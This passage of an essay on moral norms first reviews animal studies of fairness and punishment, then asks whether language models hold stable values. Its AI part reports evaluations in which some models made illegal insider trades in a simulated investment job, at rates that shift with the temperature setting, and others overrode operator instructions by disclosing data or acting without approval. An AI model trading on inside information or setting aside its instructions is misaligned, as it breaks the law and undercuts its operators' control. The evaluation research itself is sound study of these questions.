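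Other chimpanzees might be able to make such demands. Behdadi (2020) defines moral agents by their participation in practices of holding one another responsible, and uses dogs and their relatives as the test case. Dogs invite play with a bow and use further signals to keep it friendly. They may stop playing with a dog that is too rough, and that dog can signal that it meant no harm. Behdadi compares these exchanges to asking for an explanation and giving an excuse. An advantage of this approach is that observers can watch the practice, but they still need a reason to call it moral, since people also apologise for bad manners at cards.

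Behdadi later argues in *Moral Patiency Partially Grounds Moral Agency* that we have some reason to ascribe a degree of moral agency to every moral patient. This claim is about how we should treat others, and it would not show that an animal had moral motives. Simoneau-Gilbert (2025) argues instead, in *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?*, that moral agency comes in degrees and can exist without responsibility. This view departs from the usual definition, which requires a moral agent to be responsible, but it suits descriptive work better. A researcher could find out how much Duane understood and how well he could restrain himself before anyone decided whether to blame him.

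### What the observers would have to find out

The observers of the unknown colony know nothing yet about its members' motives. Rowlands could use the test proposed for Dahl's definition and check whether finders call more readily when the others are hungry. The observers would also have to rule out that finders call only to avoid being driven off.

Tomasello would ask whether two members that search for food together treat each other differently from two that happen to meet at the same spot. A searcher that signals to its partner before giving up, but doesn't signal to a member it merely met, may recognise a commitment. De Waal, like Westermarck, would focus on how well-fed bystanders react. Behdadi would look at what happens after the group drives off an offender, particularly whether the offender makes some gesture that the others accept before they let it back.

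Darwin's condition is harder to test. A member that ate silently yesterday without being caught might call sooner today. This could be something like remorse, or the member may have found more food than it can eat alone. Korsgaard would need evidence that a member can consider an urge and reject it as a bad reason. Observers might see a member start to chase a silent eater and then stop, but they could not tell from this whether it had judged the chase to be wrong or had only grown tired.

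## Whether animals object to wrongs and unfairness

Westermarck and de Waal would both look at how an animal responds to a wrong that has not affected it. An animal that protests at its own treatment may only be frustrated, like a person who hits a vending machine after losing a coin in it. Even a severe penalty may involve no rule. Brown-headed cowbirds lay their eggs in other birds' nests and sometimes destroy the nest of a host that throws the egg out. Andrews and colleagues class this as punishment by the injured party, but a cowbird can do it without any idea of how hosts ought to behave. Frustration is a poor explanation when a bystander intervenes, because the bystander has lost nothing, so it seems more likely to be upholding a rule. But bystanders can have interests of their own, and much of the dispute about animals concerns those interests.

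### How much depends on bystanders

Katrin Riedl and colleagues, who tested chimpanzees, and the philosopher Rachell Powell treat third-party punishment as part of what a social norm is. On their view, a group whose bystanders never punish has no norms. Schlingloff and Moore, and Schmidt and Rakoczy, make what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes as a weaker claim, that third-party punishment is the only adequate behavioural evidence of a norm. They argue that a victim who retaliates may be defending only a personal preference. Kristin Andrews, Simon Fitzpatrick and Jonathan Birch think third-party punishment is good evidence of a norm but that norms can exist without it. According to Westra and colleagues, Birch sees punishing as one of many activities that norms regulate. A community could then have a norm against interfering in other people's quarrels, which bystanders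 would follow by doing nothing.

Humans do punish on behalf of others, at least in the laboratory. In an experiment reported in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, one player entrusted money to another, who could send back half of it, a quarter or nothing. An onlooker could then pay to punish the second player. Onlookers punished unfair players more than fair ones, even when the punishment was hidden from the punished player and so could not teach that player anything. But people were less likely to punish as onlookers than as victims (an effect size of 0.81, which psychologists usually call large), and they spent less on punishment (an effect size of 0.65). *Rethinking Norm Psychology* cites evidence that children pay to punish from the age of six.

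*Third-party punishment by preverbal infants* (Kanakogi, Miyazaki and colleagues, 2022) reports something similar at eight months. Whenever an infant fixed its eyes on a figure on a screen, a stone fell and crushed the figure. Across five experiments with 120 infants, they came to look more at figures that had behaved antisocially. The infants gave up nothing by looking, though, and may have had other reasons to watch those figures.

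Kanakogi and colleagues describe third-party punishment as unique to humans and apparently universal, but its universality is doubtful. Marlowe (2009) found that the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, would punish a player who gave them a poor share in an economic game, but seldom paid to punish one who gave a poor share to someone else. The Hadza have rules about sharing meat, so a definition of morality that required third-party punishment would wrongly exclude the Hadza. It seems best to treat such punishment as good evidence of a norm, and its absence as weak evidence against one.

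### Cucumbers and grapes

The best-known evidence that animals object to unfairness comes from animals protesting at their own treatment. In 2003, Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal tested five female brown capuchin monkeys in pairs. An experimenter gave each monkey in turn a small rock, and the monkey got food for handing it back. When the neighbour earned a grape, which capuchins much prefer, the monkey offered cucumber was less willing to trade or to take the food than when both earned cucumber, and some monkeys threw the cucumber at the experimenter. They also refused more often when the neighbour got a grape for doing nothing.

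Brosnan and de Waal concluded that the monkeys were averse to inequity, meaning they objected to getting less than another monkey for the same work. But the monkeys also refused cucumber more often than in the baseline when the experimenter put the grape in an empty cage next door. They may have turned down cucumber because they could see something better. They may also have expected a grape after watching a neighbour get one, or resented getting a worse reward than before if they had earned grapes in an earlier session. None of these explanations requires a monkey to compare its share with anyone else's.

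Some later studies reported aversion to inequity in chimpanzees, macaques, crows and several other animals, while others found none. *Does Knowledge of the Partner's Need Affect Food Sharing* notes that results on inequity vary with apparently minor details of the experiment or the animals' housing. By contrast, experiments have consistently found that capuchins return favours when they share food.

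### Disappointment with a person

In *Social disappointment explains chimpanzees' behaviour in the inequity aversion task*, Engelmann, Clift and colleagues (2017) proposed another explanation. A chimpanzee that refuses poor food may be disappointed in the experimenter, who could have given it something better. It would then matter that a person chose the food, but not what the neighbour got.

Researchers tested nine chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo. When a chimpanzee took a tool from an apparatus, a piece of preferred food went into a trap, out of reach, and a less-preferred piece landed where the chimpanzee could get it by putting the tool back. Just before this, the preferred piece had gone to the neighbouring room, which was sometimes empty and sometimes held a partner who could eat it. A person moved the food for some chimpanzees, and a machine moved it for others. The researchers counted how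 often a chimpanzee failed to put the tool back within 30 seconds.

The chimpanzees refused food in 26.1% of trials when a person distributed it, compared with 2.4% when a machine did. A partner's presence did not make them refuse more. With a human distributor, they refused most when the neighbouring room was empty, perhaps because seeing another chimpanzee eat made them keener to eat too.

The comparison between person and machine is weaker than those percentages make it seem, because each chimpanzee met only one of the two distributors. A few fussy animals in the group that met the person could account for much of the difference. The comparison between working with a partner and working without one, which counts against inequity aversion, is stronger because every chimpanzee did both.

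Self-interest is another possible explanation, since the chimpanzees may have been trying to get better food from the experimenter, which would have been pointless with a machine. Engelmann and colleagues think this unlikely because the chimpanzees hardly ever begged, and they threw the tool out of the room in fewer than 2% of trials. Most of them dropped it or sat in a corner with it. But zoo chimpanzees have years of experience with researchers, and some may have learned that a researcher who wants cooperation will respond to a quiet refusal.

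If the chimpanzees were disappointed, Westermarck would not count the emotion as moral, because it depends on what happened to the chimpanzee itself. Rowlands might, because in his example Smith is indignant about a snub to himself. A chimpanzee's disappointment could be morally laden in the same way if the chimpanzee were reacting to being treated without regard. If it had merely predicted that people hand over grapes, its disappointment would be no more moral than surprise.

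### Data from 302 animals

Most of these experiments used very few animals. *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (Ritov, Völter and colleagues, including Engelmann, 2024) therefore pooled original records that researchers supplied from 23 of 30 eligible studies, covering 18 species, 302 animals and 60,430 observations. In every study the animal could accept or refuse a reward, usually by trading a token for it.

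They made three comparisons. Their results appear below as odds ratios, where 1 means that the animals refused equally often in both conditions.

| Comparison | Animals | Odds ratio for refusal | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A partner does better than the subject, against all other conditions | 302 | 1.29 | 0.97 to 1.72 |
| The subject sees better food, whoever gets it, against no better food | 302 | 1.67 | 1.11 to 2.60 |
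| A partner gets the better deal, against better food merely on show | 244 | 1.00 | 0.68 to 1.41 |

Animals refused more often when they saw better food, but seeing a partner receive it did not increase refusals further. This second comparison is the most direct test of whether animals compare themselves with others. Separate analyses of the 81 chimpanzees and the 43 capuchins also found no significant effect of inequity. Similar procedures with humans do find an effect.

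The result removes much of the support for the original interpretation, but it does not prove that animals never compare shares. The interval for the last comparison includes a 41% increase in the odds of refusal. Averaging across species could also hide an effect in one of them. Ritov and colleagues left out all the studies of dogs, which have often reported aversion to inequity, because those studies usually count how many commands a dog obeys before it stops. They also left out experiments in which animals choose between distributions or work together for food. The seven studies whose data they couldn't get are a smaller worry, since only one had found aversion to inequity.

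### A case for bonobos

A few months later, *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions* (Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues, 2025) reported new experiments with six bonobos at Leipzig Zoo. The researchers cite the meta-analysis but did not design their work as a reply to it.

Their first experiment repeated a token exchange from 2009, with grapes in view whether or not any bonobo received one. They pooled their results with the 2009 records, for a total of nine bonobos and 2,027 trials. The odds that a bonobo would trade were 3.25 times higher when its partner got the same food than when the partner got a grape (95% interval 2.2 to 4.8). The 2009 researchers analysed their bonobos together with chimpanzees and orangutans and found no aversion to inequity. The same bonobos showed a clear effect when analysed separately, so averaging across species may hide an effect in one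 of them.

But although the effect is large, refusals were rare. The six bonobos refused in only 57 of 1,138 new trials, so a couple of stubborn individuals could have produced much of the effect. Radovanović and colleagues checked for this by leaving out one pair of bonobos at a time, but each bonobo belonged to several pairs, so its influence would remain. The experiment also had no condition in which a grape went to an empty room, so the grape's movement, rather than the partner getting it, may have put the bonobos off.

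The second experiment addressed that problem by repeating Engelmann's experiment, in which a person or a machine gave out the food, with or without a partner present. The bonobos refused most when a machine gave a partner the better food. This fits aversion to inequity and cannot be disappointment with a person. But they did not refuse more when a person favoured the partner, although they had done so in the first experiment. Radovanović and colleagues say they have no plausible explanation for this. Only three bonobos worked with the machine. At first the animals could not see which food went to the empty room, so the researchers had to modify the machine and repeat the condition without a partner.

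Some evidence suggests that bonobos compare their rewards with others', but it comes from very few animals and is partly inconsistent. If it holds up, it would be relevant to Baumard and colleagues' account of how fairness evolved. It would still not meet Westermarck's condition, since a bonobo that refuses carrot because its partner has a grape is objecting to its own share. Better evidence would be a bonobo that refused a grape because its partner had only carrot, or that protested when two others received unequal rewards.

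Bonobos in the first experiment also seemed to tolerate inequality better when the favoured partner was one they often groomed. A reaction that depends on who benefits is not impartial in Westermarck's sense. But the analysis had only about a 28% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so the result may not replicate.

### Chimpanzees that see a theft or a killing

Riedl and colleagues (2012) tested whether chimpanzees would punish theft from others. After one chimpanzee pulled a tray of food away from another, either the victim or a third chimpanzee could make the tray collapse so that the thief lost the food. Dominant chimpanzees collapsed the tray when their own food was stolen, but not when the food was another chimpanzee's, even if the victim was a relative.

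The retaliation could maintain a normative regularity if it deterred theft, since the definition covers penalties from victims. It also has a selfish explanation, because a chimpanzee that punishes thieves is less likely to have food stolen again. The failure to punish thefts from others counts against the view that chimpanzees uphold a general rule against taking food, but bystanders might still enforce other rules. Chimpanzees may see nothing wrong in a strong animal taking a weaker one's food, in which case Riedl's bystanders had no offence to punish.

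Collapsing the tray also did not help the victim. When Riedl and colleagues (2015) later gave young children several ways to respond to a theft, the children preferred to return the item to its owner. An animal bystander that cared about the victim might likewise have ignored a device that could only destroy the food. This supports an objection reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that such experiments do not capture all the ways animals might punish.

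Claudia Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues (2015) studied how chimpanzees react to infanticide, an offence they seem more likely to mind. Adults tolerate behaviour from infants that they would not accept from one another, so killing an infant might break a norm. The researchers showed captive chimpanzees videos of unfamiliar chimpanzees attacking an infant. The captive chimpanzees watched these videos longer than videos of adults fighting or of chimpanzees hunting monkeys, but did not generally become more agitated.

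The chimpanzees had no stake in what happened to strangers on a screen, so the experiment avoids some selfish explanations. But they may have looked longer only because the scene was unusual or because infants hold their attention. A mother might also have reason to study a dangerous male. Even if the chimpanzees noticed that a norm had been broken, they did nothing to uphold the norm. Disinterested judgement would explain their interest, but animals could show the same interest without it.

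Chimpanzees have also made an effort to watch someone punish a human who had behaved badly. But according to Andrews and colleagues, the human had behaved badly towards the chimpanzees themselves, so this is closer to enjoying revenge than to upholding a rule.

### Policing fights

Some primates break up fights between others without taking sides, which researchers call policing. Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues (2012) recorded it in captive chimpanzees. Policing was frequent in one group, where the introduction of new females and a change of rank between two males had unsettled relations. Only the two top-ranking males did it, and they were more likely to step in when a conflict was complex. In three other groups policing was rare, but high-ranking females did it too, and it was more common when the group was unstable. The researchers suggested that policing might reflect a concern for the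 community.

Jessica Flack and colleagues (2006) tested what policing does by temporarily removing the males that did most of it from a large captive group of pigtailed macaques. They recorded who groomed, played with and sat beside whom. Without the policing males, the monkeys had fewer partners and kept more to small cliques. A small amount of policing therefore seems to help maintain much of the group's social life, although removing powerful males could also have affected the group in other ways.

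Under a broad functional definition such as Haidt's or Bryson's, this is strong evidence that policing does part of what a morality does. It is weaker evidence that policing upholds a rule. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* points out that impartial intervention involves no punishment and that those who intervene gain a stable group, more allies and a more secure rank. High-ranking animals can stop a fight with little risk of retaliation, which explains why they usually do the policing. The article reports that in the largest observational study to find costly punishment by outsiders among chimpanzees, outsiders intervened in only 14 of 175 observations.

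An animal may benefit from stopping a fight without stopping it for that reason, just as a police officer may draw a salary and still care about the law. But policing has another problem as evidence of moral disapproval, because an animal that separates two fighters treats both alike. A parent may likewise separate quarrelling children just to get some quiet, without any opinion about who started it. Policing has the impartiality Westermarck wanted but shows no sign of resentment. It would help to know whether the animal treats the aggressor differently from the victim after the fight.

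### Fish, monkeys and bees that gain by punishing

The encyclopedia describes cleaner wrasses as arguably the clearest case of third-party punishment in animals. Males chase females that bite a client fish, even though it is the client that gets hurt. Nichola Raihani and colleagues (2010) studied this by replacing the client with a plate of fish flakes and prawn. Cleaners prefer prawn to flakes, just as they prefer a client's mucus to its parasites. Whenever a fish ate prawn, the experimenters took the plate away to mimic a bitten client leaving. Males chased females that had eaten prawn, and the females were then less likely to eat it again.

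Few other animal experiments show so plainly that a penalty changes the offender's behaviour, so this is good evidence of social maintenance. But the male is not really a third party, because he loses his meal too when the female bites, and he eats better once she stops. The same doubt applies to the unknown colony, where a hungry member that drives off a silent eater has itself missed a meal.

Wild vervet monkeys are a similar case. T. Jean Arseneau-Robar and colleagues (2016) watched fights between neighbouring groups, which often pause and start again. During the pauses, females attacked males that had stayed out of the fighting and groomed males that had joined in. Both the penalty and the reward seemed to work, since males that received either fought more than they usually did when the fight resumed. The females did this mainly when good food was at stake, so they too had something to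 gain.

In honeybees the gain is genetic. Workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Other workers eat most of these eggs while sparing more of the queen's. Hamilton's theory explains why. A worker's relatedness to a son of the queen is 1/4. Her relatedness to another worker's son is 3/8 if that worker is a full sister and 1/8 if the two have different fathers. If a queen has mated equally with *n* males, a fraction 1/*n* of the workers are full sisters to any given worker, and her average relatedness to other workers' sons is

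1/8 + 1/(4*n*).

If a queen mates with one male, her workers are related to their sisters' sons by 3/8 and to the queen's sons by 1/4, so they should prefer their sisters' sons. Their relatedness to their sisters' sons falls to 1/4 with two mates and 0.15 with ten. Honeybee queens usually mate with ten or more males, so selection favours workers that eat other workers' eggs and rear the queen's sons instead.

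Tom Wenseleers and Francis Ratnieks (2006) compared honeybees with several species of wasp and found that fewer workers laid eggs where policing was more effective. The threat of losing eggs therefore seems to have made workers more restrained over many generations. It is less clear whether policing restrains any particular bee. If she inherits a tendency not to lay and would keep it however others treated her eggs, policing helped to produce her instinct but does not maintain it. Powell takes seriously the idea that bees have norms but is sceptical that chimpanzees do. That follows if third-party punishment is what makes something a norm, but it is also a reason to doubt that third-party punishment tells us much about morality.

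### Separating the explanations

No experiment so far has separated a bystander's concern for a rule from the bystander's other possible motives. Researchers could do so by showing the same act to animals from a group whose customs it breaks and to animals from a group whose customs it does not break.

Suppose researchers find one group of chimpanzees whose members leave food alone once another chimpanzee has it in front of her, and a second group whose members readily take it. After eating well, a bystander from each group watches from its own room as one chimpanzee takes food from another. The bystander has two levers. One drops the stolen food out of everybody's reach, but the bystander loses a grape by pulling it. The other lowers a screen, so the bystander can no longer see or hear what is happening.

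In some trials, the researchers would let the taker get at the bystander's own food later, and in others they would make sure the two never meet. In some trials, a machine would tip the victim's food into the neighbour's room, so the victim would lose as much without anyone taking it. Other trials would include an event that is just as unusual but harmless, such as an owner handing over all her food.

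| Why the bystander might act | What it should do |
|---|---|
| To protect its own food | Drop the food only when the taker could rob it later |
| To escape the victim's distress | Lower the screen, whether a chimpanzee or a machine caused the loss |
| Because the event is unusual | React as strongly to the harmless surprise |
| To uphold its group's custom | Drop the food when taking it breaks that custom, even if the taker is no threat |

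If bystanders behaved as in the last row even when the taker was a friend and the victim a stranger, they would meet most of Westermarck's conditions for moral disapproval. De Waal would have the evidence of disinterested judgement that he found missing. To show that the group maintains the custom, researchers would also have to find that takers became less likely to take food afterwards. Turiel would still ask whether the bystanders objected to this breach differently from other breaches, and Korsgaard would ask whether they could question their own objection.

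A third lever that returned the food to the victim would show whether bystanders that refuse to punish would still help. The researchers should also run the experiment with people, including people like the Hadza. If human bystanders seldom gave up anything to punish the taker, a chimpanzee's failure to do so would be weak evidence that chimpanzees lack norms.

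## Whether an AI system has stable values of its own

Researchers have much more verbal evidence about language models than about animals, but it is harder to tell what this evidence shows. A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Anyone can question one, while nobody can ask a chimpanzee why it ignored a theft. Asked Turiel's questions about hitting, a model will probably answer that hitting is wrong even if the head teacher allows it, because it hurts. But the model has learned from text in which people say such things, so it could give this answer without having any view about hitting.

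### Moral agents without minds

The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) that a machine can be a moral agent without having a mind. They count a system as an agent if it and its surroundings can affect each other (interactivity), it can change its own state without an outside stimulus (autonomy), and experience can change the rules by which it operates (adaptability). They count an agent as a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. A program that orders drugs for a hospital and learns from past demand would probably qualify, since its orders can help or harm patients.

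A language model that answers one question and stops is interactive but hardly autonomous or adaptable. The same model may meet all three criteria when it is part of an AI agent, which adds memory, tools and the ability to continue a task without further prompting.

Floridi and Sanders separate being the source of a harm from being responsible for it, so they don't use "moral agent" in the usual sense. Their criteria also don't require a system to have values. The hospital program could leave a ward without morphine because of a bad forecast, whether or not anything in it corresponds to concern for patients. The definition is useful for deciding which systems people should monitor and correct, but not for deciding whether a system has a morality.

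Kenneth Einar Himma argued in 2009 that a moral agent must be able to choose freely and to understand right and wrong, and that both abilities require consciousness. In *Moral Zombies* (2021), Carissa Véliz argues that a moral agent must be sentient, meaning able to feel pleasure or pain. She thinks that one must have felt pain to understand what it means to inflict it, and that a program that feels nothing cannot value anything.

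Véliz's argument matters more here, because a system might hold values without being responsible for its acts, but it could not hold them if only beings that feel can value. Her claim about pain seems too strong, since people born unable to feel physical pain can still understand that torture is wrong. She could answer that these people experience other kinds of suffering, such as grief, while a machine without feelings would experience none.

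*Artificial Persons* takes the opposite side, using the political philosopher John Rawls's idea that persons have two "moral powers". One is the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation and to be moved by them. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of a good life. The paper argues that neither power requires sentience. On some theories, wanting something includes being disposed to feel pleasure when one gets it. On others, wanting something is only being disposed to bring it about, and a machine without feelings might have that disposition. Rawls wanted an account of persons that citizens with different philosophies could share, so his account could not depend on one of these theories.

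This is a good reason for a state not to make personhood depend on a disputed theory of mind. But it does not show that Véliz is wrong about valuing, because a disputed theory can still be true.

*Artificial Persons* also denies that present systems have the two powers, and doubts that a neural network of the current type could ever have them by itself. People exercise these powers over a whole life. A system that ran for only a few minutes might feel something, but it could hardly pursue a conception of a good life. To do that, it would need memory, continuing commitments and stable dispositions, which designers would probably have to build in deliberately.

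### Drawing words from a distribution

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that drawing a token this way does not make the system an agent that could be responsible for what it produces.

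Keshet thinks that a responsible agent must be able to commit itself to a course of action, which requires having thoughts that mean something to it and being able to regard its actions as its own. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't one is mistaken, whereas a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is only malfunctioning, because the reading means nothing to it. Keshet compares models to the thermometer because he thinks their output has meaning only for the people who read it.

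Keshet's argument depends mainly on the claim that a model learns statistical patterns in language without grasping what the words mean. The random draw is less important to the argument than the title suggests, because Keshet would not count a program as choosing even if it were set to take the most probable token every time.

Some experiments count against a simple version of this claim. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe a model that Li and colleagues trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and its moves changed when researchers altered that representation. Learning to predict symbols can therefore produce a representation of what the symbols are about. But a model can represent a board without being committed to anything. Freire and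 colleagues also do not think such findings establish understanding in the human sense.

Keshet also says that training does not involve sampling. That is true of the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text that people have written. In later stages, developers commonly have the model generate its own answers, score them and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A model trained this way has learned from its own scored answers as well as from human text, although this process doesn't amount to deliberation.

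Keshet limits his conclusion to systems that learn by predicting the next token and generate text by sampling, including those that write out their reasoning before they answer. His conditions for responsibility would apply to any being, but a machine built on other principles might meet them. Himma's and Véliz's conditions would also apply to any future machine, and would exclude only those that lacked consciousness or sentience. In one survey that Freire and colleagues cite, AI researchers gave a median probability of 1% that an AI system with subjective experience existed in 2024, and 70% that one would exist by 2100.

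Keshet gives an example that researchers can investigate without settling these questions. A model may assert in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises, justify breaking them in another, and be unable to reconcile the two. People contradict themselves too, so it matters how often models do this and what makes their answers change.

### Three dilemmas in five wordings

If a system holds a value, its decisions should change when the morally important facts of a situation change, but not much when only the wording does. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine models for this in three simulated jobs.

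In the first job, an agent that monitors an industrial plant detects a chemical leak. An engineer asks it to intervene, but its instructions are to wait for approval. In another, a technical-support agent decides whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer who has already turned down an upgrade because of the cost. In the last, a customer of a financial company asks what happens to her data, and the agent's instructions are to link to the privacy policy rather than explain it.

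The researchers wrote five versions of each dilemma with the same facts, and raised the stakes in five steps. The leak, for example, ranged from a contained breach to one that would poison a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. They ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times. They also wrote versions with no dilemma, in which everyone concerned wanted the same thing and the relevant authority allowed it. They scored four properties.

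| Property | What a high score requires |
|---|---|
| Verdict stability | Rewording the dilemma does not change how often the agent acts |
| Monotonicity | As the stakes rise, the agent acts more and more often, or less and less often, or as often as before |
| Decisiveness | The agent acts in nearly all runs or in hardly any |
| Pareto viability | When everyone concerned and the authorities agree on an option, the agent takes it |

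Decisiveness at a given level of stakes is 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent acts. An agent that acts half the time scores 0, and one that acts 90% of the time scores 0.64. The overall score is the fourth root of the product of the four scores, so a model that scores 0 on any one property scores 0 overall.

No model did well in every job. Average scores ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6, and success in one job did not predict success in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak but 0.21 on the question about data. At one level of stakes, rewording a dilemma changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of acting by 99 percentage points. For the other models, the largest such change ranged from 46 to 97 points.

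These are the largest gaps that Libert and colleagues found for each model, so they don't show what rewording typically does. The models also responded to facts that mattered. Claude Sonnet recommended the more expensive plan in 96% of runs when it cost slightly more, but in only 2% when the extra cost was half the customer's monthly pension. In the chemical dilemma, all the models that weren't already intervening almost every time intervened more often as the danger increased. Wording seems to interfere with the models' response to moral considerations but not replace it completely.

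The question about data shows that the scores do not depend on which value a model favours. Claude Sonnet explained the company's practices in nearly every run, while Kimi K2.6 followed the instruction to hold back in 85% to 90% of runs, yet both scored about 0.8. Claude Sonnet lost points because it gave the details even when the legal team had found errors in the internal documents and the customer preferred to read the policy online. Its Pareto viability was only 0.43, and the fourth root of 0.43 is 0.81, so it must have scored close to 1 on everything else. We would probably say that a person who behaved like this valued openness but applied it too rigidly.

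Libert and colleagues accept that training models to raise these scores might make the models more rigid. They also offer two explanations of the inconsistency, both of which fit their data. A model may have an underlying policy that the wording partly obscures, or it may have no policy beyond its varying responses to different wordings.

They conclude that such agents are not yet the kind of thing people can meaningfully align with human values. Three dilemmas are thin evidence for this, especially without human participants for comparison. It seems better to ask whether each value is stable separately. Claude Sonnet's openness withstood rewording, but its verdicts in at least one of the other dilemmas changed.

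### When the settings change the verdict

In a separate test, Libert and colleagues used an older scenario in which an AI system manages investments and can trade illegally on inside information. They varied the *temperature*, a setting that controls how often the model picks less probable tokens. At zero, it always picks the most probable one. They ran seven models 300 times at each of 11 settings from 0 to 1.

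DeepSeek V3.1 made the illegal trade in 5.3% of runs with the setting at zero and in 53.3% with it at 0.6. Qwen3's rate rose from 1.7% to about 30%. Mistral Small traded illegally in 59% to 76% of runs at every setting, while Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS always refused.

Temperature has no moral significance, and whoever deploys the model can change it. Any claim about how strongly DeepSeek V3.1 avoids fraud must therefore specify the temperature. If anything has a disposition to avoid fraud, it is the model together with its settings, instructions and tools. Temperature made no difference for the three models that always refused, so this difficulty does not affect every model or every value.

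### A ranking that appears after averaging

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) concluded more favourably, in *Utility Engineering*, that the preferences of language models already reflect coherent value systems. One sign of coherence is the absence of cycles. If a model rates cruelty as worse than betrayal, and betrayal as worse than sacrilege, it should not rate sacrilege as worse than cruelty, because no ranking could produce all three answers.

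Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five models by asking which of two stories described the worse wrong. The wrongs included physical harm, emotional harm, unfairness, disloyalty and offences against sanctity. The stories came in six levels of severity, and the researchers presented each pair in both orders, making 12 sets per model and 60 in all.

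In 36 of the 60 sets, the choices fitted a single ranking in the weak sense that the model followed it at least half the time for every pair. Only 8 sets fitted when the threshold was 90%. Reversing the order of the two stories changed the ranking, or the point where it broke down, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of them, Grok moved physical harm from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second least bad.

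But when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models had an orderly ranking. All four put physical harm first and disloyalty last, as most people did in an earlier study. The table uses invented figures to show how averaging can produce such a ranking. It gives how often a model picks the first wrong in each pair as the worse one.

| Pair | First set | Second set | Average |
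|---|---|---|---|
| Cruelty or betrayal | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Betrayal or sacrilege | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Cruelty or sacrilege | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In the first set of answers, cruelty usually comes out worse than betrayal, betrayal worse than sacrilege, and sacrilege worse than cruelty. The second set contains the reverse cycle. Averaging the two sets gives a consistent ranking of the three, although the model did not follow that ranking in either set. This objection applies to Mazeika and colleagues' conclusion to the extent that they pooled answers before looking for cycles.

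In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell also found that the preferences models express can change with the format of the question. So a questionnaire's results may depend on its design as much as on anything in the model.

Wasson and colleagues took each answer from the first token, before the model could reason, and other researchers have found that models can reach different conclusions when they elaborate first. Some of the variation may also be reasonable, because mild and serious disloyalty need not rank equally. People can also hold values that they cannot rank. Someone may care about both loyalty and the sacred without being able to say which matters more, and Huckleberry Finn's values openly conflict. An inconsistent morality is still a morality in the descriptive sense. The effect of reversing the stories is stronger evidence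 against stable values, because a choice that depends on which story comes first does not depend on either value.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has studied values outside such tests. *Values in the Wild* (Saffron Huang, Esin Durmus and colleagues, 2025) identified more than 3,000 values that Claude expressed in about 300,000 real conversations. Some, such as helpfulness, appeared in many kinds of conversation, while others, such as healthy boundaries in relationship advice, depended on the subject. In about 3% of conversations, Claude resisted the values that users expressed.

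These conversations are more realistic than forced choices between two wrongs, and they suggest that some values recur across many situations. But the researchers didn't repeat the conversations in different words to see whether Claude would express the same values. They also used Claude to identify the values, so its tendencies may have affected the results.

More capable models have come out since these studies, and they may be more consistent, but the evidence so far doesn't show that newer models always are. GPT-5.2 was the most stable of the five models in the ranking test, but GPT-5.4 came last in the three simulated jobs, behind the much older Llama 3.3.

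### Imitation and competence

A model could give the same right answer every time only because it had memorised it. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature*, Julia Haas and colleagues (2026) distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the relevant moral considerations. Models have learned from text that includes the standard moral tests, the accepted answers and long discussions of both, so an answer may be a copy of moral reasoning rather than an instance of it. Haas and colleagues call this the "facsimile problem".

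Three models never made the illegal trade in 27,000 runs with altered names, tools and wording, which looks like a very firm value. But the scenario was already public, so their developers may have trained them to recognise it. Libert and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart, and wrote their three new dilemmas partly for this reason.

According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, Haas and colleagues recommend testing models on cases they have not seen before, then varying details that matter morally and details that don't. For example, a lie to one's spouse is easier to excuse if it protects a surprise party, but the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model should take account of the party and ignore the day. They also recommend varying the format, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question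 when it was multiple-choice and when they had to answer briefly in their own words.

Most existing tests do not separate imitation from competence. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, points out that they mainly check whether a model's judgements match human ones. According to *Discerning What Matters*, by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), many also use ready-made cases that highlight the morally important features, so the model does not have to find them. Kilov and colleagues instead assess whether a model can identify those features, weigh them, explain why they matter, reach a coherent judgement and notice when it needs more information. Libert and colleagues report that models struggled to pick out the relevant features among irrelevant details.

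To score these skills, someone must decide which features are relevant. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) partly avoids this by testing whether a model identifies the same moral features after changes that should not matter. This makes the test easier to run on many cases, but a model could pass by consistently identifying the wrong features.

Learning by imitation does not rule out competence. A child who says that hitting is wrong because it hurts may only be repeating her mother. If she also objects to pinching, which her mother has never mentioned, we have more reason to think she understands. The same standard seems fair for a machine, although it is much harder to find a case unlike anything in a model's training text. Keshet would not accept even excellent performance on new cases as proof, since he denies that behaviour alone can show that a system's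 words mean anything to it. To persuade him, researchers would need evidence about what happens inside the model.

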